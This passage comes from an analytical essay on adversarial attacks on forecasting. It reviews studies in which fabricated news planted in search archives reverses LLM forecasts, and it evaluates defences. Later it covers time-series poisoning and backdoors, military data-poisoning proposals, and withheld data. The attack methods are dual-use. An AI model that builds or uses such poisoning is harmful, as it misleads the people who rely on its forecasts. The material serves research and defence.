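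When the adversary wanted a "yes", one fabricated article per question flipped 56% of the forecasts that started below 0.5, five flipped 74%, and ten flipped 89%. Flip rates can make an attack look stronger than it is, because a move from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a flip. One article raised the average probability by 0.13, and ten raised it by 0.27. Some forecasts moved much further. Five false reports of financial trouble raised the forecaster's probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 0.15 to 0.95. In its written reasoning, the forecaster described the invented events as recent and confirmed.

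Some forecasts would have flipped without any attack. Language models' answers vary somewhat between runs, and a second run with nothing added flipped 12% of forecasts. Adding articles might also move a forecast, regardless of their content. To measure this, Lu and Zhang gave the forecaster five neutral articles per question, which covered the topic but gave equal weight to both answers. These flipped 30% of the eligible forecasts to "yes", compared with 74% for five slanted articles, so the slant accounts for 44 percentage points.

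They ran this control only with five articles, so the 56% figure can't be corrected in the same way. The false claim must account for only part of it, but it is hard to say how much.

The neutral articles had such a large effect partly because almost any coverage pushed the small models' forecasts towards "yes". Their average forecast was 0.20 when they found no articles and 0.46 when they found three to five. This made them poor forecasters even before the attack. The basic version scored 0.159 without search and 0.250 with it, which is no better than always answering 0.5. Only 15% of the questions resolved to "yes", so always answering 0.15 would have scored about 0.127. Because genuine news swayed these models so easily, their results are weak evidence of how a good forecaster would respond to false news.

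### Publishers' names and strict filters

The articles' apparent publisher made no difference. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites, or outlets that were common in the archive, and the average forecast moved by about 0.21 in all three cases. The forecaster never considered the publisher in its reasoning, and its prompts gave it little reason to. They included instructions to rate each article's relevance and extract useful facts, but no question about who had reported them.

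A filter can screen articles by publisher before they reach the model. When Lu and Zhang admitted only the 2,000 most common publishers, articles from unknown sites had no measurable effect. But the name attached to a crawled article is weak evidence of who wrote it, so they recommend proof of origin, such as signed news feeds or verified domains.

A stricter relevance filter made the attack more effective. Lu and Zhang tested a more careful forecaster that kept at most five highly relevant articles, while the basic one kept ten relevant ones. Without an attack, the careful forecaster scored better (0.184 versus 0.250). But its filter measured whether an article was about the question, and the adversary had written its articles about that question. On a scale of 1 to 6, fabricated articles had an average relevance of 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, so the stricter filter mostly removed genuine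 news. With five fabricated articles in the archive, they made up 3.7 of the 5 articles that the careful forecaster kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the basic one.

When the adversary tried to push every forecast to the opposite side, the careful forecaster's score worsened to 0.372 and the basic one's to 0.346, so the careful forecaster went from being the more accurate of the two to the less accurate. The filter may not be the only cause, because the careful forecaster also had different instructions, which were to rely on base rates and distrust reports from a single source. Those instructions evidently didn't protect it, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the filter's.

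### What larger models do with a false story

Better models might be more sceptical of fabricated news. Zhang and Stadie tested Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about share returns over a few days and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. The news came from nine archives, each covering two weeks of 2026.

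They ran two tests because the attack can fail in two ways. The system may not find the article, or it may find the article without changing its forecast. In the first test, they placed one fabricated article at the top of the five passages the model read. They then counted reversals, which are forecasts that switched from opposing the adversary's side to favoring it.

The article reversed 82% of opposing stock forecasts and 74% of opposing market forecasts. Some of the stock reversals happened by chance, because many of the original forecasts were close to zero and could easily change sign. Running the system again without the article reversed 17% of opposing stock forecasts and about 5% of opposing market forecasts. With the article, the reversal rate for stocks ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20.

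As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position. It changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for the fabricated article. They conclude that the invented claim causes the effect, not the added document. That seems right, but the control doesn't show that models respond more to false news than to equally dramatic true news. The fabricated articles reported major events chosen to move each forecast, while the genuine ones were articles the system had not retrieved.

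The models had little ability to check the story. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Any report of an event after the end of a model's training is new to it, whether true or false. The models could still tell the articles apart to some degree. They picked out the false passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was false, a hint that a real forecaster doesn't get.

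The forecasting prompt warned that the evidence might be unreliable and asked the model to weigh it critically. Even so, systems that searched once gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts, and only 6% of their explanations expressed any doubt that it had happened.

### Whether the system finds the article

In the second test, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. Four of the five designs that searched once or a few times and made a single forecast found the article in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which combines keyword matching with a search by meaning, found it in 15%.

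Their versions of the Bridgewater and xAI systems found it much more often. The table compares them with the best simple design on stock questions. The middle column covers 100 questions and the other two cover 60.

| System | Runs that found the article | Reversals when the article was supplied | Reversals when the system searched for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 17% | 80% | 33% |
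| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 88% | 54% | 33% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 90% | 93% | 41% |

The thorough search that helps these systems forecast well also exposes them to the attack. Ten agents phrase their queries differently, and at least one usually finds the false story. Thorough search can also protect them. An AIA agent read about 22 passages, so the false article was a smaller share of what it read than it would have been among five. This helped when the agents ran on the three models used in most of the experiments, but with Grok 4.20 the same system reversed its forecast 96% of the time.

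The right-hand column is the best guide to what an adversary would achieve. Its figures are far below 82%, and they include chance reversals. The simple design reversed 20% of opposing forecasts even in runs that never found the article, so most of its 33% is noise. A system's results are steadier across runs when it combines several forecasts, and a plain group of eight reversed only 9% of the time with no attack. If the rebuilt systems are about that steady, the article accounts for roughly 24 percentage points of the AIA system's reversal rate and 32 of the Grok system's.

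The Grok system found the article in 90% of runs and reversed 93% of the time when given it, but reversed only 41% of the time overall, probably because the two tests exposed it to the article to different degrees. When Zhang and Stadie supplied the article, all eight forecasts drew on it. In the search test, they counted a run as exposed if the system had read the article for even one of the eight forecasts, and the other seven could outweigh that one in the average.

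The AIA supervisor should be a safeguard, since it is meant to check disputed points. In 29% of attacked runs, its output included a remark that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only when it had high confidence in its own forecast, which happened in 10 of 300 runs when the article was supplied and in 15 of 180 runs in the search test. In 11 of those 15, the replacement moved the forecast towards the adversary's side.

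### Frozen archives and the open web

Stadie and Zhang attacked copies of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system that they had rebuilt from published descriptions, not the real systems, although Stadie also co-wrote the AIA report. Instead of the live web, the copies searched archives of only about 2,900 to 4,500 short passages each. The original AIA Forecaster also uses what Alur and colleagues call an internal corpus of high-quality news, where a fabricated story might never appear. The figures of 88% and 90% therefore describe how these designs perform when searching a small archive, and the companies' own systems could do better or worse.

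A larger archive doesn't necessarily keep a false article from being retrieved. The archive Lu and Zhang used would have held roughly two million articles in an average 60-day window, and their forecasters still retrieved 84% of the fabricated ones. However, these forecasters looked at the 20 closest matches, while most of the simple designs in the other study read only five passages.

Both pairs of researchers put the articles directly into an archive, whereas on the open web a crawler might miss an article or collect it too late. The archives were also frozen, so nobody could respond to the story. Walmart denied the Litecoin partnership, and a system that searched afterwards might have found both the false report and the denial. Neither study shows how quickly a correction would undo the damage.

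There is some evidence that AI systems pick up false articles from the live web. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. But presumably no genuine article competed with it, and the chatbots weren't asked for a forecast. Zhang and Stadie decided against a live test because they would have had to plant false financial news.

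### Two stories that contradict each other

An adversary may simply want to make a forecast unusable, whichever way it moves. Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of destabilising attack on 41 stock questions. They gave the model two fabricated articles, one implying a rise and the other a fall, and expected the model to become cautious. Each article is a false signal, but the pair is meant to work like injected noise.

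The forecasting system became more confident when it was given fabricated articles. The researchers had set in advance the minimum forecast that a user would act on, such as a move of 1.5% over five days for a single share. Without fabricated articles, 68% of forecasts fell below the minimum, compared with 30% with one article and 31% with two contradictory articles. The typical forecast was also nearly twice as large under attack.

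Adding a second, opposing article mainly changed the direction of the forecasts. With only one article, 86% of forecasts moved in the direction it suggested, but only 44% did once the opposing article was added. For shares in Texas Instruments, one system originally forecast a rise of 0.6%. Given articles about an invented supply deal with Apple and an invented antitrust suit, it forecast a rise of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was. In most cases order mattered less, and the content of the articles usually determined which one the forecast followed.

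Zhang and Stadie used another model to assess the 614 explanations that the models wrote in response to both articles. It classified 83% as mentioning the contradiction and none as hedging on the direction.

The prompt, which required a single number and didn't allow the model to refuse, may have contributed to this. A person who expected either a large rise or a large fall would want to report a wide range, but the model could express doubt in its number only by moving it towards zero. It could also have expressed doubt in its explanation, but did neither. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster did a little better because its agents took different sides and their forecasts partly cancelled out. Under attack, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, down from 76% without an attack.

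This is a mixed result for the adversary. A confident forecast doesn't warn the user to wait or look for other evidence, as a hesitant one might have, but the adversary can't predict what the user will do with it.

### Why average accuracy hid the harm

A user might expect to notice an attack because the forecasts get worse. Zhang and Stadie checked this for the attack with one article, by comparing the stock forecasts with what the shares actually did. The forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The picture changes when the questions are split by whether the adversary's direction turned out to be right:

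| Questions | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with the article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| 96 where the article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The adversary had to choose a direction before the outcome was known, and was right about half the time. The large loss on one half of the questions and the large gain on the other nearly cancelled out. The forecaster was now copying the adversary's guesses, which were about as good as its own, so anyone who traded on its forecasts would have been making the adversary's bets. The pattern was similar for 37 shares in ForecastBench.

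This concealment depends on the adversary being right about half the time and on the forecaster having been no better than chance to begin with, as it was on these questions. If *h* is the share of questions on which the adversary's direction is right, accuracy under attack is about 0.86*h* + 0.15(1 − *h*). In this test *h* was 0.52, which gives 52%. If the adversary were right only 30% of the time, accuracy would drop to 36%, and the user would probably notice. A forecaster that is normally right 80% of the time would have become noticeably less accurate.

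Lu and Zhang's results fit this explanation. When the adversary pushed forecasts to the opposite side, the careful forecaster's Brier score roughly doubled, so the harm was plain. But when the adversary pushed every forecast towards "no", the score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because 85% of the questions resolved to "no".

### Passage filtering and partitioned retrieval

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences that act while the system is gathering evidence, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. In passage filtering, a model reads each retrieved passage and removes those it classifies as fabricated. In partitioned retrieval, the system divides its archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median. A single article is in only one part, so it can influence only one of the eight forecasts, and one forecast can't move the median far.

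Both defences stopped most of the harm from a single article, but they also changed decisions when there was no attack. Part of that change is ordinary variation between runs, which the last column shows.

| Defence | Reversals without it | Reversals with it | Decisions changed when there is no attack | Decisions changed by a plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
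| Partitioned retrieval | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of partitioned retrieval, because the undefended system had the article in all eight of its forecasts. In a fairer test, where the systems ran their own searches, the defence reduced reversals from 22% to 14%.

Filtering removes genuine news because the model can't distinguish new events from invented ones. The filter removed nearly every fabricated article, but also 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the fresh genuine articles used as controls. After filtering, only 37% of the forecasts that had been confident enough to act on stayed confident and kept the same direction. Partitioned retrieval reduced the response to fresh genuine news by about a third because each article reached fewer of the forecasts. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, but accuracy was near chance on many of these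 questions, so it could not have fallen much.

Changes to the attack that took few resources beat each defence on its own. The two defences together resisted those changes, but they discarded 39% of genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast, where the simplest system needs one. A heavier attack also beat the combination, by a criterion that Zhang and Stadie had fixed beforehand. This finding is less certain than the others, because 18% of opposing forecasts reversed under the heavier attack, compared with 9% under no attack, and with only 42 questions the difference could be chance.

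Lu and Zhang got similar results with a method related to partitioned retrieval. Their system makes one forecast per article and takes the median. A single article then flipped the forecast 18% of the time, down from 56% and not far above the rate without an attack. A stronger attack still succeeded, but the method also improved ordinary accuracy, because the small models no longer grew more confident with every extra article.

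Partitioned retrieval also requires control of the archive, and a company that searches the open web can't divide the web into parts. So the systems that found the false article most often can't use this defence, at least in the form tested.

Neither study included a check that is already in use. Cassi, a company whose system leads the ForecastBench rankings, compares its forecasts on prediction-market questions with the market price. According to Bastani and colleagues, if the two differ widely, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. In the Tether case, the market price implied a 0.09 chance of insolvency and the manipulated forecast was 0.95, so a check like this would have triggered a review. The review might not have changed the forecast, because the same false articles could have misled the reviewing model. The check also works only when there is a market on the same question,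 and an adversary with enough money might move the market price.

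## Injected noise

Unlike a fabricated news story, injected noise is not meant to push a forecast in a chosen direction. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use "noise" more broadly, for at least three kinds of error.

Noise is ordinarily random, as when a thermometer reads a little high one day and a little low the next for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "strategic noise" for errors that suppliers of data introduce for their own benefit. It mentions the fashion chain Zara, which predicts demand at each shop partly from what the shop's manager asks for. Popular items are scarce, so a manager may ask for more than the shop needs. There is ample evidence that many managers have distorted their requests, which they did to get more stock and not to ruin the forecast.

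The third kind looks random, but an adversary has computed each change for its effect on the forecast. Such changes can do much more damage than random ones of the same size. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that predicted the next 48 values of a series from the previous 96, with inputs altered by up to 2% of the series' mean. On traffic data from Istanbul, the average error of a GPT-4 forecaster was 0.779 with clean inputs, 0.864 with random changes and 1.214 with crafted ones. The gap was smaller for TimeGPT, a model built for time series, on data from an electricity transformer, where the errors were 0.192, 0.193 and 0.198 in the same order. In a few comparisons, random noise did slightly more damage than the crafted changes.

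Injected noise, in the strict sense, is random error that an adversary adds on purpose. With strategic noise and crafted changes, someone chooses each false value for its effect on the estimate. The forecaster may be unable to tell which of the three is present, because a single altered value looks the same in each case.

### A flatter relation between evidence and outcome

Suppose a forecaster predicts the size of a rival's attacks from the volume of its radio traffic. In accurate records, each extra unit of traffic goes with two extra units of force, so the fitted line has a slope of 2. The weekly volume has a variance of 4. The rival then randomly sends dummy messages in some weeks and holds back real ones in others. The recorded volume is still right on average, but the added noise also has a variance of 4.

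A forecaster who fits a line to the noisy records will get a slope of 1. The epidemiology paper *Reflection on modern methods* gives the general formula:

fitted slope = true slope × input variance / (input variance + noise variance) = 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1

The line flattens because many weeks with very heavy recorded traffic are really ordinary weeks with a lot of dummy messages, and the attacks that follow them are ordinary too. The same happens with very quiet weeks. Collecting more noisy records doesn't help, since the slope would still be 1. Noise in the recorded size of the attacks would be less harmful, because it would make the slope less certain but would not flatten it.

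While the noise continues, the flat line is the better one to use. The table shows the average squared error of each line, assuming for simplicity that traffic determines the size of an attack exactly. A forecaster who ignored the traffic and always predicted an attack of average size would have an error of 16.

| Line used | Error when new traffic counts are accurate | Error when new traffic counts are noisy |
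|---|---|---|
| Slope of 2, from accurate records | 0 | 16 |
| Slope of 1, from noisy records | 4 | 8 |

A forecaster who learned from accurate records and doesn't notice the noise does no better than one who ignores the traffic. The rival can also gain by stopping the noise. If it has sent dummy messages for years and stops just before a major offensive, traffic that is 6 units above average means an attack 12 units above average, but a forecaster who learned from those years will predict only 6.

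A forecaster who knows the size of the noise can correct the slope by dividing it by the ratio of variances, here 0.5. Researchers usually estimate the noise by measuring the same thing several times and seeing how much the readings differ. This method assumes that the errors in separate readings are unrelated. But every listening post would hear the same dummy messages, so their readings would agree and the noise would seem smaller than it is.

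When a model has several related inputs, noise does not always weaken a relation. *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution* notes that correlation between inputs can produce an upward bias. If the forecaster also counts trains, which tend to increase with radio traffic, noise in the traffic data leads the model to give the trains some of the weight that belongs to the traffic.

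### A wider range of normal results

Noise also makes unusual readings look ordinary. Suppose the same forecaster raises an alarm whenever weekly traffic is more than two standard deviations above average, which is 4 units if there is no noise. Suppose too that real preparations for an attack add 5 units. If the readings follow a bell curve, the results are roughly these:

| Situation | False alarms a year | Chance of noticing real preparations in a given week |
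|---|---|---|
| No noise, alarm at 4 units | 1 | 69% |
| Noise, alarm still at 4 units | 4 | 64% |
| Noise, alarm raised to 5.7 units | 1 | 41% |

Once the noise starts, the forecaster has to accept either four times as many false alarms or a much lower chance of noticing an attack. The wider range also makes crafted changes harder to detect, because they can pass for ordinary measurement error, as researchers have found with weather observations.

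False alarms are expensive if each one means calling up reservists, so people tend to raise the alarm threshold. An adversary can exploit this by causing false alarms.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October 1973, although Egypt had massed its forces beside the Suez Canal in full view of the Israelis on the other bank. Egypt had massed forces there several times before without attacking. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) reports that Egypt held exercises near the canal from May to August, and that Israel prepared for battle each time but slowly lowered its guard. In The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the historian Zaki Shalom writes that Egypt held exercises almost every year, and that Israel feared an invasion but none came.

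Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had also made threats he did not carry out. He called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but did not act that year. By 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence saw him as "a case of crying wolf".

The exercises count as injected noise if Egypt held them to make troop movements a poor guide to its plans, but some may have been only for training. The signs of calm in the last days before the war were false signals of intention. On 4 October Egyptian media announced that 20,000 reservists had gone home, and according to Jewish Virtual Library, military cadets were told to resume their courses on 9 October.

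An analyst can reasonably learn something from harmless exercises. Someone who starts with no idea how often build-ups lead to war might use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next one leads to war at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones. The chance is 50% at the start and falls to 17% after four. The rule assumes that whatever produces the build-ups doesn't change, which is false if the rival is waiting for the analyst to relax. Even at 17%, mobilising is worthwhile if a surprise attack would do more than six times as much harm as an unnecessary mobilisation.

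People who misjudged the danger cited the exercises as a reason, which is good evidence that the exercises influenced them. Israeli intelligence argued in early October that Egypt was holding its annual exercise. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* reports that the CIA's Middle East expert agreed, because Egypt had held exercises in the previous two years. An Israeli intelligence officer, Aryeh Shalev, reminded the prime minister that his directorate had been right to dismiss a similar scare in May.

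But the October build-up was much larger than the one in May. Syria now had 850 tanks near the front on the Golan Heights, where it faced Israel, up from 250 earlier in the year. It also had 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries there, up from two. By 5 October, five of the six senior Israeli analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, even though they had lived through the same false alarms as their superiors. The people who read the directorate's reports did not know that these analysts disagreed with its conclusion.

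Many accounts mainly blame what Israelis already believed. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* attributes the failure largely to "the concept", a conviction that the Arab states would not start a war. Shalom lists reasons for this conviction, including Israel's military superiority, divisions among the Arab states, and Sadat's reputation as a weak leader. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) explains the American failure similarly, saying it seemed illogical for Egypt and Syria to attack a much stronger country.

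The American error is weak evidence that the surprise could have happened without the false alarms. The United States had not had to mobilise for any of them, yet its analysts were wrong too. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes a review from that December that called their conclusions "starkly" wrong. But the analysts relied heavily on Israel's judgement. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, complained that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

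The exercises and the concept are better seen as parts of one explanation. If build-ups are as common before peace as before war, seeing one should not change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of war, and Israel's estimate was already very low. The same exercises would not have helped Egypt against an opponent that expected war. Noise is therefore useful when an opponent already holds a mistaken belief that favours the adversary. The exercises probably protected Israel's mistaken belief more than they created it, because they gave officials a harmless explanation for a build-up that should have made them reconsider.

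Israel still received a warning from another kind of evidence. Early on 6 October, a highly reliable agent told Israel that war would begin late that afternoon, and Israel soon told Washington it was certain of an attack. The attack came at two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than Israel expected.

### How one altered value affects later forecasts

Many forecasters predict the next value of a time series, such as a daily price, from its most recent values. An autoregressive model does this by taking a weighted sum of those values. To forecast further ahead, the model treats its first forecast as data and repeats the calculation, so an error in the latest value also affects later forecasts.

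In the simplest version, the model forecasts each value's distance from the average by multiplying the previous value's distance by a fixed number. With a multiplier of 0.9, 59% of a false change to the latest value remains after five steps (0.9⁵ = 0.59). With a multiplier of 0.3, only 0.2% remains. A false change of 1 unit moves the forecasts by a total of 9 units over all future steps in the first case and about 0.4 in the second. A model learns a multiplier as high as 0.9 when each value is a good guide to the next, so false data distort forecasts most in the series where past data are most useful.

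Noise in the past records flattens this relation as well. If the noise has the same variance as the series itself, the model learns a multiplier of 0.45 instead of 0.9. It then predicts that real changes will fade much faster than they do.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) is an early study of deliberate attacks on such models. The adversary knows the model and can alter, within a budget, the recent values it uses as input. NIST would call this evasion rather than poisoning, despite the title, because the adversary doesn't interfere with training. The attack is also directed, since the adversary wants the forecasts to follow a path it has chosen.

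In their small example, a forecaster predicts each day's value as 0.5 times the previous day's minus 0.6 times the value from the day before that. With 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the forecasts for Wednesday to Friday are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. If the adversary raises Tuesday's value to 3, they become 0.9, −1.35 and about −1.22. One forecast rises and the next two fall, so an adversary who guesses could easily push forecasts the wrong way. Alfeld and colleagues instead calculated the best attack. Over 1,000 randomly generated models, it clearly beat both the best of 100 random attempts and a simpler method that altered one value at a time.

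They also simulated an attack using American natural gas prices from 2014, on a model that used five past values to forecast ten days of prices. The adversary could only raise past values, and only by a small total amount. It succeeded in creating false peaks on the fifth and tenth days, but when it tried to create dips on those days, it largely missed the first because that required changes it was not allowed to make. Attacks also weakened as the permitted total change shrank, so the researchers suggested inspection and legal penalties as defences.

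Later researchers have removed some of the assumptions that made this adversary so powerful. The earlier adversary could see all the recent values before altering any of them, as a company falsifying its old accounts could. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019), the adversary has to act day by day without knowing what comes next. It changes the events themselves rather than the records, and can use an estimate of the model if it doesn't know the real one.

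Larger models are also vulnerable. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six models that had learned from many kinds of series, and found that forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the values just before the forecast period. The damage varied widely. On solar power data, attacks increased the error of a model called TimesFM by about 49 times its original size when the adversary had full access to the model, and by about three times when it could only send queries. For another model, UniTS, the increases were 34% and 6%. These averages include tests in which the adversary could alter every input by an amount equal to the series' variance, which is not small, although Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as minimal.

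An adversary may need to alter only a few values. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked when the model was confident and the expected error was large. They raised the error to as much as 2.42 times its normal level while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps.

Recent work also includes poisoning in the stricter sense. The attack in *BadTime* (2025) corrupts some of the training data so that the model later responds to a hidden trigger, a pattern in its inputs. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a version in which the false forecast can come some time after the trigger. Its experiments inserted the false pattern at 3% of the time points in the training data.

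### Medians and coordinated majorities

Robust estimation, the usual statistical response to false values, limits how far any one report can move an estimate. Suppose ten reports should all read 50, but one reads 500. The mean rises from 50 to 95, while the median stays at 50. If the false report were 5,000 instead, the mean would be 545 and the median would still be 50.

The median fails if an adversary controls a majority of the reports. If six of the ten read 500, the median is 500, while the mean is 320. A smaller group can also shift the median somewhat when honest reports differ. Suppose seven honest reports are spread evenly from 44 to 56, with a median of 50. Adding three very high false reports would move the median to 53, but making them more extreme would not move it further.

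The median also gives self-interested suppliers less reason to lie. Suppose the median is 50 and each supplier wants the estimate to be close to its own true value. A supplier whose true value is 60 gains nothing by reporting 600, because it is already above the median, and a report below 50 could only move the estimate further away. If the forecaster used the mean, the supplier could bring the estimate closer to 60 by exaggerating. Chen and colleagues extended this result to linear regression with any number of inputs, and found a family of methods under which a group of suppliers cannot gain by lying together.

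This does not contradict the case of the captured median, because a majority that really wants 500 can get it by reporting honestly. The guarantee applies only to suppliers who want an estimate close to their own true value, not to an adversary who wants the estimate to be wrong or a shop manager who always wants more stock than the shop needs.

These protections reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that any method that removes the incentive to lie has, in the worst case, at least twice the squared error of the best-fitting line. A method that always stays close to ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, must therefore be open to manipulation. Even when all the reports are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster who uses the median needs about 57% more reports to match the precision of the mean.

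Robust methods also handle a few wild values much better than a little noise in every value. In the radio example, no single week stands out, so a line fitted with medians would have a slope of about 1, like an ordinary fitted line.

### Military proposals

Chinese military writers have proposed corrupting the data that an enemy's AI systems use. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, that recommends attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. The attacks on data include feeding in junk, inserting corrupted examples, and changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The article also suggests flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's computers, which would do harm even if the enemy recognised and discarded the noise.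 A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists "data pollution" among its techniques.

The Chinese army has demonstrated a more traditional method. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, which used AI to help choose targets, fired at the decoys and gave away its own positions, and the umpires ruled that it had lost more than half of its artillery units. The decoys and imitated signatures were false capability signals, and Defense One reports no case of China poisoning an enemy's data in war.

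An American proposal goes further in calling for covert action in peacetime. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI. He thinks this could be lawful under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action and requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. These are his personal views, and he gives no example of anyone poisoning a military AI system's data.

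Conti writes that corrupted data might make a system more likely to misidentify a vehicle but could not guarantee an error. Rivals could retaliate in kind, and the United States is vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States.

He expects much of the benefit to come from lost trust, because commanders who doubt their AI would go back to slower human judgement. That would work only if they noticed something was wrong, and they might not if the system stayed as confident as the language models that were given contradictory news.

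## Withheld data

Withheld data may be harder for a careful forecaster to detect than injected noise, because it leaves only a gap in the record, and most datasets have gaps that no adversary caused. How much harm a gap does depends on why the data is missing.

### Smaller samples and biased samples

Suppose a rival tests a new missile 100 times, and a forecaster learns the results of 60 tests, of which 6 succeeded. If clouds hid the other 40 from the forecaster's satellites, the sample is smaller but still unbiased, and the true success rate is probably near 10%. If the rival hid those 40 because they succeeded, the sample is biased and the true rate is 46%. More observations would improve the estimate in the first case, but in the second they would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong rate, because the rival would keep hiding its successes.

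Statisticians call the second kind of gap "missing not at random". *Partial Identification under MNAR Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) defines it as a gap where the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. Such gaps often arise without an adversary. The paper cites a study of earnings surveys in which people with very low or very high earnings were the most likely to leave the question blank. An analysis that left these people out might get average earnings about right but understate inequality. Nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals report missing data, and about 70% of those drop the incomplete observations.

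### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed asking what the missing data could be at worst, instead of assuming that they resemble the rest. If *m* is the share of tests that the rival hides and *v* is the success rate among visible tests, the true rate must lie between these limits:

lowest = (1 − *m*)*v* = 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%

highest = (1 − *m*)*v* + *m* = 0.06 + 0.4 = 46%

The lower limit is the value if every hidden test failed, and the upper limit is the value if every hidden test succeeded. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls these worst-case bounds, because they require no assumptions about the missing data and so give the widest range that fits what the forecaster has seen.

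More visible tests do not narrow this range if the rival still hides 40% of the total. With 60 visible tests, chance could easily put the visible success rate off by 8 percentage points. With 6,000, that error would be less than 1 point, but the range would still be 40 points wide. The forecaster has to uncover hidden tests to narrow it. If the rival could hide only 10% of all tests, the range would be 9% to 19%.

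*Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) applied the method to an American survey of whether 6,812 people had jobs in 1991. Of these people, 18.4% gave no answer, and 78% of the rest were employed. The employment rate for the whole group was therefore between about 64% and 82%. Sampling error added only about one percentage point of uncertainty in either direction to each limit, much less than the 18-point gap between them.

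The survey also came with weights, the standard correction for people who don't respond. These gave an employment rate of 79.6%, which is within the bounds but implies that about 87% of the missing people had jobs. Other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to work than those who stayed, so the weights may well have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Researchers could not have detected this from the answers alone.

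Worst-case bounds are often too wide to guide a decision. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys in 1953 but gave them up as too conservative. The bounds also fail when the missing quantity has no natural maximum, because a single hidden value could be arbitrarily large.

A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming a motive for the rival. If the rival wants to look weak, its hidden tests presumably went at least as well as the visible ones, which puts the true rate between 10% and 46%. If it wants to look strong, the range is 6% to 10%, which is narrow enough to be useful. But a forecaster who misjudges the motive will probably exclude the true rate.

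### Why silence might give itself away

A forecaster who knows a rival's motive for withholding data can treat the rival's silence as evidence. In the early 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, this evidence is strong enough to make withholding data useless.

Imagine 100 rivals whose missiles have success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each knows its own rate, wants to look strong, and can either prove its rate or say nothing. The steps below follow an example about students' grades by Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*:

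1. Suppose that only rivals with rates above 90% disclose them. The silent ones average 45%, so the forecaster assumes 45% for each of them.
2. Silence now makes any rival with a rate between 45% and 90% look worse than it is, so these rivals disclose too. The average for those still silent falls to 22.5%.
3. Rivals with rates between 22.5% and 45% then disclose, and the average falls to about 11%. This continues until the forecaster treats silence as a rate of 0%.

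Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a shorter proof, which he credited to Grossman. In it, a salesman may conceal facts about a product but cannot lie. He can always disclose everything, so he never lets the buyer's estimate fall below the product's true quality. A buyer who understands this will be right on average, so the buyer can overestimate some products only by underestimating others. Since the buyer underestimates none, every estimate must be exact.

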